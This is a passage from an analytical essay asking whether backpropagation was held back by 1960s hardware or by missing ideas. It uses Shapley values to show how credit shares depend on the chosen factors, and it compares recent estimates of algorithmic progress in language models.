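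The systems people built followed a similar trend. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), the compute used to train record-setting systems doubled about every 20 months between 1952 and 2009, rising from around 10⁵ FLOP to 3 × 10¹⁴. At a steady growth rate, the record would have been about 10⁷ FLOP in 1965 and a few times 10¹⁰ in 1986. The parity experiment would have been close to the record in 1965. NETtalk was close to the record when it appeared, but it would have used hundreds or thousands of times the 1965 figure. These comparisons are rough because the trend rests on only ten systems, but they suggest that a run could be possible on the best machine of its day and still be far larger than anything researchers were attempting.

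### What one run leaves out

These calculations assume that the researcher already knows what to run. Somebody discovering backpropagation would have had to choose a step size, a number of hidden units and a range of starting weights. If a run failed, they would not have known whether the cause was a bad choice, a programming mistake or a bad method. Trying every combination of five step sizes, four network sizes and five sets of starting weights takes 100 runs.

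On a 7090, 100 runs of the parity network would have taken about three hours. 100 runs of NETtalk would have taken between ten weeks and eleven months of continuous computing. They would have cost $110,000 to $2.3 million, well above the $40,000 or $50,000 of an Office of Naval Research grant. Skipping the silent inputs would have cut the lower cost to about $16,000, but a researcher would first have had to persuade a computing centre to give up the machine for days at a time.

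Waiting for results also slowed small experiments. Most users of large computers in the 1960s handed in a deck of punched cards and collected the printout hours later, often the next day. At one run a day, 100 runs take about five months of working days, even if each uses only two seconds of computer time. Hinton could look into the puzzling results of his first backpropagation program straight away. Time-sharing, which let several people use one computer interactively, spread during the 1960s but reached the centres of symbolic AI first.

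The larger experiments would also have needed someone to prepare the data. NETtalk's 1,024 words needed only phonetic transcriptions, which a typist could have punched onto cards. The digit network needed thousands of scanned images, and A History of AI, an educational website, reports that the US Postal Service supplied 9,298 of them. Larry Roberts of MIT was working with digitised pictures in 1963, so scanning was possible, but he was analysing scenes of simple blocks and did not need thousands of labelled examples.

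Arithmetic was a smaller problem. Machines without floating-point circuits could use whole numbers with the decimal point in a fixed position, and a program could look up the sigmoid in a table instead of calculating it. Both shortcuts save time but introduce rounding errors. If the network failed to learn, someone testing the unproven method would have had to consider those errors as a possible cause.

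Minsky told Olazaran that in the 1960s learning "efficiently" meant learning in "a few thousand trials", whereas by 1989 a million was "not so bad". Exclusive-or took 2,232 presentations and would have met the older standard, but parity took 45,200, about ten times too many, even though the run lasted only minutes. Someone who judged a method by its number of trials could therefore have rejected backpropagation even on a machine fast enough to run it.

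### Who could have done it, and what would have followed

By the early 1960s, anyone with an account at a university computing centre, including Rosenblatt, could have trained a network on exclusive-or or parity. Rosen's group could have done it once it had its own computer in 1964. Papert was therefore right about the small demonstrations, and slow hardware does not explain why nobody made them.

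NETtalk would have been feasible from about 1960 for someone who could get several days on a 7090, and much easier once the 6600 was available. Few network researchers had such access. The digit network would have been a major project even on a 6600. Neither experiment could have been run "with ease".

A successful run on exclusive-or in the 1960s would probably not have started a research programme. Specialists already knew that a hidden unit could solve the problem, and Minsky and Papert's main argument was that success on small tasks is weak evidence of success on large ones. Papert later asked whether people should be more impressed that the 1980s network learned exclusive-or at all or that it learned "so slowly and laboriously".

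But a researcher in the 1960s could have begun to test that argument. An eight-input parity network with eight hidden units has 256 possible patterns and about 80 adjustable numbers. If it needed the same 2,825 passes as the four-input version, training would have taken a 7090 about 80 minutes and cost $90 to $370. Nobody could have known in advance how many passes it would need, but an experiment would have measured that. A series of such runs would have been better evidence than Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement or David Block's hopeful reply to it.

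NETtalk persuaded people partly because of technology that did not exist in the 1960s. Its output went to a speech synthesiser, so audiences could hear it babble at first and gradually become intelligible. They could also compare it with DECtalk, a commercial program based on hand-written rules. DECtalk pronounced English better but had taken about 15 years of research, while Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had developed NETtalk in a summer. Dennis Klatt, whose work DECtalk was based on, objected that the part comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years. Even so, the contrast impressed network researchers. A 1965 version that printed codes for speech sounds would have had no such program to be compared with.

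Sponsors still had doubts after NETtalk. When DARPA announced its neural network programme in 1988, Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, called the programme a gamble. He said people believed that large networks would do well on large problems, but the theory was "not good enough to support that statement". An official in 1965 would have had much weaker evidence.

Werbos's experience also suggests that being able to run an experiment was not enough to start a research programme. He had enough computer time for his political forecasting, so he could also have run a small network, but he did not publish such a run, and no programme followed.

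The hardware explanation is stronger for NETtalk than for four-input parity. NETtalk took roughly 500 to 3,000 times more computation. In the mid-1980s, researchers could run it overnight on their department's own machine for a couple of hundred dollars at most. In 1965, they would have needed days on a 7090 or hours on one of the few 6600s, and someone in charge of the machine would first have had to believe that the parity result was worth following up.

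## The view that ideas and hardware cannot be credited separately

In a single answer to Olazaran, Minsky blamed both a lack of good ideas and slow, expensive computers. If he was right on both counts, better ideas and faster computers were each useless without the other, and it is hard to see how anyone could say what percentage of the revival came from each.

Economists call such factors complements, because more of one raises the value of the other. Issues in Science and Technology's *Technology and Growth* reports Richard Nelson's argument that dividing up the credit for growth makes little sense when equipment, skills and technology are complements. He was criticising growth accounting, which subtracts the growth explained by extra labour and capital and attributes much of the rest to technical advance. Nelson (1994), in *An Agenda for Formal Growth Theory*, found the same interdependence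 in a 1952 survey by Moses Abramovitz, who wrote that using new knowledge "virtually always involves some gross investment" in equipment. Nelson also described Paul David's work on electricity. Most of the fundamental advances came before 1900, but productivity did not benefit much until the 1920s, after many smaller inventions and changes in how firms worked.

### How the Shapley value divides credit

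One way to judge a factor is to ask what would be lost without it. If the revival needed both the method and the computers, removing either would have prevented it, so each gets 100 per cent of the credit and the total is 200 per cent. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease has several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions attributed to separate exposures can add up to more than 100 per cent.

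In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint result into shares that always add up to the whole. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explained it by imagining the participants arriving one at a time in random order. Each receives whatever its arrival adds to the result, and its Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all possible orders. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, this is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including equal shares for participants with interchangeable roles.

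With two factors there are only two orders. Let *v* be what a set of factors achieves, M the training method and C the computers of the 1980s. Then

share of M = ½ [*v*(M) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(M and C) − *v*(C)]

Suppose a convincing demonstration of trained hidden units counts as 1 and anything less counts as 0. New computers without a method achieve nothing, so *v*(C) is 0. If the method would have worked on old machines, as Papert assumed, then *v*(M) is 1 and the method's share of the credit is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, or all of it. If the old machines were too slow, as Minsky assumed, then *v*(M) is 0 and the method's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or half.

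Shapley's method gives ideas and hardware half the credit each, regardless of how hard either was to obtain. Rumelhart worked out backpropagation with pencil and paper, while cheap computers took an industry decades to develop, but the shares would be the same if the idea had been harder to obtain. In Shapley's own example, a pair of gloves sells for $1 and a single glove is worthless. If one person has a left glove and another has a right glove, each gets 50 cents.

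Shapley's formula accounts for scarcity only if the calculation includes the substitutes. With three owners of right gloves and one owner of a left glove, it gives about 8 cents to each right-hand owner and 75 cents to the left-hand one. Rumelhart's group, Parker and le Cun all had versions of backpropagation by 1985. If they are the three right-hand owners and the computers are the left glove, the discoverers together get a quarter of the credit instead of half. But several companies made suitable computers, and including three of them makes the two sides symmetrical again, so each side gets half.

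### Adding and splitting factors

Papert would not have given the method all the credit for the revival. He told Olazaran that trying backpropagation earlier "wouldn't have made any difference", because nobody was paying attention. Someone who agrees can add institutional support as a third necessary factor, alongside the method and the machines. The three factors can arrive in six orders, and in each order the last to arrive gets all the credit because it completes the set. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so its average share of the credit is a third.

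Hardware's share of the credit has fallen from a half to a third, although the computers have not changed. The sponsors and meetings were there all along, but the two-factor calculation treated them as given.

Splitting one factor into two also changes how credit is divided. Backpropagation required both smooth units and a way to carry the error backwards, and different people had worked on each in the 1960s. If both count as necessary factors alongside computers, and all three get equal credit, ideas get two-thirds of the total.

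Computing can be split too. Shapley analysed a landlord's field and the labourers who work it, neither of which can produce anything without the other. The same analysis can treat the method as the landlord and ten equal blocks of computing as the labourers, all arriving in random order. If the demonstration needs all ten blocks, the method's arrival completes it only when the method comes last, which happens one time in eleven. If any three blocks are enough, the method's arrival completes it when at least three blocks are already there, which happens eight times in eleven.

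| Factors listed | Ideas | Hardware | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method and new computers, but the method works on old ones | 100% | 0% | – |
| Method and computers, both necessary | 50% | 50% | – |
| Method, computers and support, all necessary | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Smooth units, backward calculation and computers, all necessary | 67% | 33% | – |
| Method and ten blocks of computing, all necessary | 9% | 91% | – |
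| Method and ten blocks of computing, any three blocks enough | 73% | 27% | – |

Only the first and last rows make a different assumption about what the experiment needed. The middle four are all compatible with Minsky's premise, yet the share of credit for ideas in them ranges from 9 to 67 per cent. The Shapley value divides credit consistently once someone has chosen the list, but the shares depend heavily on that choice.

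### The starting date and the measure of success

The split also depends on when the comparison begins, since only factors that changed after that date can receive credit. Under Minsky's premise with two factors, a comparison that starts in 1960, when network researchers had neither backpropagation nor fast enough machines, gives half the credit to each. One that starts in 1974, when Werbos's thesis already contained the method, gives all the credit to computers. One that starts in San Diego in 1981, when VAX minicomputers were on sale but Rumelhart had not yet worked out backpropagation, gives it all to the method.

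Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the choice of algorithm used for comparison has an equally large effect on measured progress. They considered a series of language models trained with more compute each year, all using one version of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The models' efficiency advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's lead widens as compute increases. Their advantage over a standard transformer stays constant at a factor of two.

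Biologists face a version of this problem with heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. If people's environments become more alike, heritability can rise even though nobody's genes have changed. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) reviews Richard Lewontin's 1970s criticisms of the statistic.

How credit is divided depends as much on the measure of success as on the baseline. If success means learning four-input parity, an IBM 7090 was fast enough and the method gets all the credit. If it means running NETtalk on a university department's own machine, cheaper computers were also necessary. If it means attracting researchers to the field, Hopfield's network deserves some of the credit, although it had no hidden units.

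Even the choice of scale can change how credit is divided. If hardware improves a result 100-fold and algorithms improve it 10-fold, hardware gets two-thirds of the credit on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the same gains raise the result from 1 to 1,000, and hardware's Shapley value is ½ (100 − 1) + ½ (1,000 − 10), or 544.5 out of a total gain of 999, which is about 55 per cent.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how long people took to do consulting, data analysis and management tasks with help from language models. It attributes 56 per cent of the time saved by newer models to training compute and 44 per cent to algorithmic progress. But the 44 per cent also includes time saved because users learned to work with the models, which is unrelated to how efficiently the models were trained.

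### How much later the revival would have come

One can measure counterfactual credit in years instead of percentages by asking how much later the revival would have come without a given factor. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure depends on how easily someone could have replaced the missing factor.

If Rumelhart had not derived the mathematics of backpropagation, someone else probably would have within three years. Rumelhart guessed that Parker had been working on a similar idea at about the same time, in 1982, and le Cun published his version in 1985. Olazaran quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

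Three discoveries within about three years are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because cheaper computers and the renewed interest in networks may have prompted all three. Perhaps none would have happened without them. The earlier discoveries, made in other fields and other decades, are better evidence.

Werbos's case shows that a discovery may have no effect on later work. His thesis came twelve years before the 1986 volumes, but if Rumelhart was right that he had never heard of Werbos, the thesis did not speed up the San Diego work. Olazaran would rather drop the word "discovery", because he thinks a method counts as one only once others have accepted it. Le Cun made a related point about the 1986 work when he wrote that "the concepts are new, if not the algorithm."

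A demonstration that people noticed was harder to replace. Without the PDP volumes, Le Cun's digit network might have served as that demonstration in 1989, three years later. But the volumes had helped to enlarge the field he was working in, so the delay could have been longer.

The effect of slower hardware progress can be roughly estimated. If computing costs after 1970 had taken ten years to fall tenfold, instead of Sejnowski's five, they would not have reached their 1985 level until 2000. A department with the same budget would have had to wait 15 more years to run NETtalk, and one willing to pay ten times as much could have run it in 1990, five years late. The parity experiment would not have been delayed, since it was already affordable in the early 1960s.

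These delays cannot be added together. If losing the San Diego group would have caused a three-year delay and slower progress in computing a 15-year delay, the two together might still have caused a delay of only 15 years, because researchers could have kept searching for a method while computers improved.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms suited to large amounts of compute because compute was growing. Researchers short of compute have little reason to look for such algorithms and no way to confirm that they work. Hinton's change of mind fits this account, since he trusted backpropagation only after running it. Slower computers might therefore have delayed the method itself, so a timing estimate that removes either ideas or hardware and assumes the other would have been unaffected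 could be badly wrong.

### When a percentage split is informative

Even so, dividing the credit is not always arbitrary, because factors that changed at different times can sometimes be separated. The invention of backpropagation, for example, came too early to explain the ImageNet result of 2012, but several later changes could explain it.

The factors are much harder to separate when they rise together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits models' capabilities to their training compute and release dates, and cautions that algorithmic improvements correlate so closely with compute that it is hard to tell which contributed more. Epoch AI, a research group that has applied Shapley values to language models, acknowledges the same difficulty.

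Experiments can break the correlation. Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same level of performance. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency over an LSTM, but the measured improvement with all the changes together was 7.9-fold. The changes partly duplicated one another, which is the opposite of what happens with complements. Studying each change alone could not have shown this.

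Cunningham and colleagues use two models to show why the interaction matters. In both, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *T* is training compute and *C* is capability. The conventional model is *C* = *A* × *T*. The alternative, which they offer as an extreme case, is *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where min means the smaller of the two. In this model, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. If *A* and *T* both rise from 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 1,000,000 in either model.

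| Model | Gain if only *A* rises | Gain if only *T* rises | Gain if both rise | Algorithms' Shapley share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = *A* × *T* | 100-fold | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 50% |
| *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T* | None | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | 25% |

Someone who saw only the beginning and the end could not tell which model was right, or whether to give algorithms half the credit or a quarter. Improving the algorithms while holding compute fixed would settle the question.

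A percentage of credit is therefore meaningful only if it comes with a stated baseline and measure of success, and a tested account of how the factors interact. The baseline must list the factors, because adding or splitting factors changes the shares.

The parity experiment comes close to meeting these conditions. The baseline is an IBM 7090 in the early 1960s, the measure is whether the network classifies all 16 patterns correctly, and anyone can check the interaction between method and hardware by running the training at the old machine's speed and precision. With that baseline and measure, the method gets all the credit. The revival as a whole does not meet the conditions, because nobody can test what would have happened if Werbos had been better connected in the 1970s or if Rosenblatt's group had had a VAX.

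## Present estimates of how much progress comes from algorithms

Estimates of how much algorithms contribute to recent AI progress vary widely, even though researchers have more evidence than historians of the perceptron do. Developers have published results for hundreds of language models, and anyone with a few graphics processors can train an old design beside a new one and compare them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After three years, the same capability would need a 27th of the original compute at the lowest rate and less than a 200,000th at the highest.

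### A scaling law with a date in it

Most later work revises or disputes an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

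Other researchers had already found scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text used to train it. Ho and colleagues added the date:

*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*ᵅ) × e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) + (*B* / *D*ᵝ) × e^(−*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable weights, or parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *Y* is the year of publication and *Y*₀ is a reference year. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from a limited model and limited text. *A* and *B* set the size of these errors. The exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and the text grow, and the rates *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink with time alone.

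In this formula, training a model a year later reduces the loss as much as multiplying *N* by e^(*a*/α) and *D* by e^(*b*/β). Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, the same 6 FLOP per weight per example as in the NETtalk calculation, so each year is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(*a*/α + *b*/β). Effective compute is the compute actually used, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the reference year.

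Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. In their published paper, they conclude that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold improvement each year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a web summary of the earlier preprint, gives a much narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. Earlier work on image recognition had found similar rates. The compute needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and a later estimate put the halving time at nine months.

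If language-model algorithms had improved at the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would have been 22,000-fold. Compute budgets grew about a millionfold in the same period, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold. Compute accounts for 58 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data.

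They also used Shapley values to attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. The shares depend on which models they compare. More efficient use of data accounts for 44 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM, but 5 per cent between a 2018 transformer and OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019.

A more basic weakness is that the formula credits algorithms with any improvement over time that does not show up in *N* or *D*, including better training text. It also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at a given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower. Versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time fitted the data almost as well as the preferred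 version, so the data could not show whether new algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large models.

### Why the gain grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested this in an experiment with small models and found a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM. They multiplied that gain by other papers' estimates for innovations they had not tested: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, and the supposed 22,000-fold gain is about 290 times as large.

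They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with each amount of compute *C*. For a transformer with components typical of 2017, the curve is

loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × *C*^(−0.089)

and for an LSTM it is

loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The table uses these curves to work out how much compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer.

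| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss above 1.9 | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280-fold |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies its efficiency gain by about 4.5. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that the size of the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses.

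A developer that switched to transformers at 10¹⁸ FLOP and then only increased its training compute to 10²² FLOP would therefore seem to have made its methods about 20 times more efficient compared with an LSTM. Developers' training compute grew year by year, so a formula like Ho's, with fixed exponents and a term for the date, can count the effect of more compute as steady algorithmic progress.

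The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, who built a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow together. With 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the new rule saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

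They take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla rule and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they counted, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains, which depend on the amount of compute, make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The figures in the table above assume the Chinchilla rule, so they include both. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years.

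### How far to trust the extrapolation

Only the first row of the table is close to the scale of the experiments, which took three days on eight graphics processors. The rest of the table depends on extrapolating two fitted curves across several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 per cent either way while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

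The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Gundlach and colleagues reported 6,930-fold in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, but more than 20,000-fold at about 10²³ FLOP in an earlier version. The share due to scale-dependent changes has stayed close to 90 per cent throughout, so it is a more robust result than any of the totals.

The gap between the current total and Ho's estimate is also larger than Gundlach and colleagues report. They compare a 3,360-fold gain with Ho's 22,000-fold gain and find a 6.5-fold gap, but the first covers eleven years from 2012 and the second covers nine years from 2014. If the compute needed halves every eight months, as Ho estimates, the gain over eleven years is about 93,000-fold, so the gap is about 28-fold. Better data, untested innovations or errors in either estimate could explain the gap.

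The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. A separate 2025 study by Sanderson and colleagues, which sorted innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones, put the gain from moving to transformers at 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with about 130-fold from the fitted curves. It also found that some smaller changes to the transformer gave a gain of only about 1.7-fold, which agrees with Gundlach's finding that such changes add little.

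Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the earlier version's figures to compare actual progress with what would have happened if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold with growing compute and 155-fold without it, which correspond to halving times of about 7 and 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress at a fixed scale after 2017 was slower still. Forethought also cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models became more efficient as compute grew. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Gundlach and colleagues had counted a constant 2-fold gain, so they may have understated the importance of scale.

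### The best models and the smallest adequate ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They converted each score *y* to log-odds, ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), and fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

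The period effect captures methods that spread across the whole field. It rose by 0.69 from the first period to the last, as much as a developer would gain by multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The developer effect captures the "secret sauce" in the paper's title, meaning methods or data that one company has and others lack.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, scored 30 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in their last, scored 85 per cent with about 5,000 times the compute. The extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the companies added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than expected from its compute and developer. OpenAI has not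 published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000-fold figure relies on an outside estimate. The main pattern holds when the analysis excludes models with compute figures from that source.

For models well below the frontier, algorithms look far more important. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. Minitron's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

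The 7.5-fold shared gain works out at about 3.5-fold a year, close to Ho's rate. But the period effect had already reached 0.70 in the middle period and did not rise in the last one. When the sample includes only the ten major developers, the shared gain falls to about 2.2-fold and is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. The result is better evidence for a single jump, mostly among smaller developers, than for a constant annual rate.

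### What the headline rates mix together

Several well-known estimates seem to agree. Ho's halving time is 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, a halving time of 6 months. *The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and others, found that the compute needed to run models fell about 3-fold a year, a halving time of about seven and a half months. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that there are "three totally different stories" behind these figures, so their agreement does not confirm any of them.

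Byrnes objects that a headline rate of algorithmic progress can combine better data, distillation and one-off gains, while readers take it to mean a steady supply of better algorithms. The one-off gains are easiest to see in Gundlach's results. Averaging the gain from the move to transformers over eleven years makes it look like an annual rate, but that one move gives no reason to expect a similar gain in the next eleven years.

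Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, as Nvidia did with Minitron. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 overview by Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, so it measures the saving only for someone who already has BERT. Byrnes accepts the 3-fold annual gain in the efficiency of running models and thinks distillation explains most of it.

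Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the remaining gain comes from the choice of training text. He contrasted Meta's Llama 2, trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, trained on large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspected that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests.

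Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data separately from that of method. They took one published method of building and training a model and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on every combination. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching methods over the same period reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

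Those savings multiply to 44-fold, but changing both at once improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a good deal, as Gundlach's did.

Their result may not apply to large models. Small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Patel and Han add that many changes in method were valuable because they prevented numerical breakdowns or saved memory, which made very large training runs possible. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

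### Reinforcement learning and the cost of running models

All these estimates largely leave out the methods behind much of the recent progress. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems at length before answering, usually on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Patel and Han write that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment left out. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such reasoning models because they lacked data on the compute those models use while answering. With the ten included, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though that was still the largest factor.

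Nobody has published a reliable annual rate of progress for reinforcement learning, because developers disclose too little about the compute they spend on it. Epoch AI reports one estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times the training compute. But a model that reasons at length uses more compute for every answer, so someone who counts only training compute will record a large gain in efficiency even if users pay more per answer.

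It is also unclear whether these gains depend on scale. Reinforcement learning can reinforce successful attempts only if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models tend to level off sooner than large ones. Forethought takes this as a sign that the gains depend on scale but considers the evidence inconclusive.

In the Epoch AI overview, Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability now falls about 10-fold a year, once reinforcement learning and other late stages of training are included. His 80 per cent interval is 2-fold to 50-fold, and he warns that his estimate might change from day to day. He also gives a reason to doubt that new algorithms account for the whole decline. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model nearly six years after GPT-2, so a 10-fold annual rate would make V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet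 the two designs are not very different.

The most careful recent treatment of the cost of running models is Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Tadepalli examined whether AI systems doing AI research could speed up their own improvement, which depends partly on how much work a fixed stock of chips can do. He relies mainly on *The Price of Progress*, which inferred efficiency from the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.8). Unadjusted prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

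Tadepalli gives that figure half the weight in an average. The other half goes to Ho's rate, the nine-month halving time for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach's gain that does not depend on scale, which was 2.6-fold over eleven years. The average is about 2.5-fold a year. Averaging is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but these are estimates of different things. Ho's rate is a doubling every eight months, compared with about every eight years for the scale-independent part of Gundlach's gain.

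### Real and apparent disagreements

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Baseline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed loss | 2012–23 | Typical published models at each date | Halves every 8 months (2 to 22) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–23 | An LSTM | 3,360-fold, 88% of it scale-dependent |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed MMLU-Pro score | 2022–25 | Models from October 2022 to September 2023 | 7.5-fold, but compute explains 80–90% at the frontier |
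| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed place on a scale that combines many benchmarks | To late 2025 | Earlier models in the same family | 6-fold a year (2 to 50) |
| Patel and Han | Training compute for a fixed score on easy benchmarks, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–25 | GPT-2's method and 2019 text | 12-fold from data, 3.7-fold from methods |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model at a fixed score, after allowing for hardware | 2024–25 | Earlier open models | 3.2-fold a year (1.5 to 6.8) |
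| Epoch AI | All training compute for a fixed capability | Recent years | Not fixed | 10-fold a year (2 to 50), a best guess |

The estimates appear to conflict most over the share of credit due to algorithms. Mertens and colleagues attribute 10 to 20 per cent of progress at the frontier to everything other than compute, including algorithms, while Tadepalli derives shares of 40 to 52 per cent for software from three other sources, one of them the *Rosetta Stone* paper. Most of the difference comes from how much compute grew in each comparison. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart, and compute grew 5,000-fold between them. A 7.5-fold gain from algorithms then accounts for 19 per cent of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli's figures assume that frontier compute grows 4.5-fold a year, or about 11-fold in 19 months. The same 7.5-fold gain would account for 46 per cent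 if compute grew at that rate.

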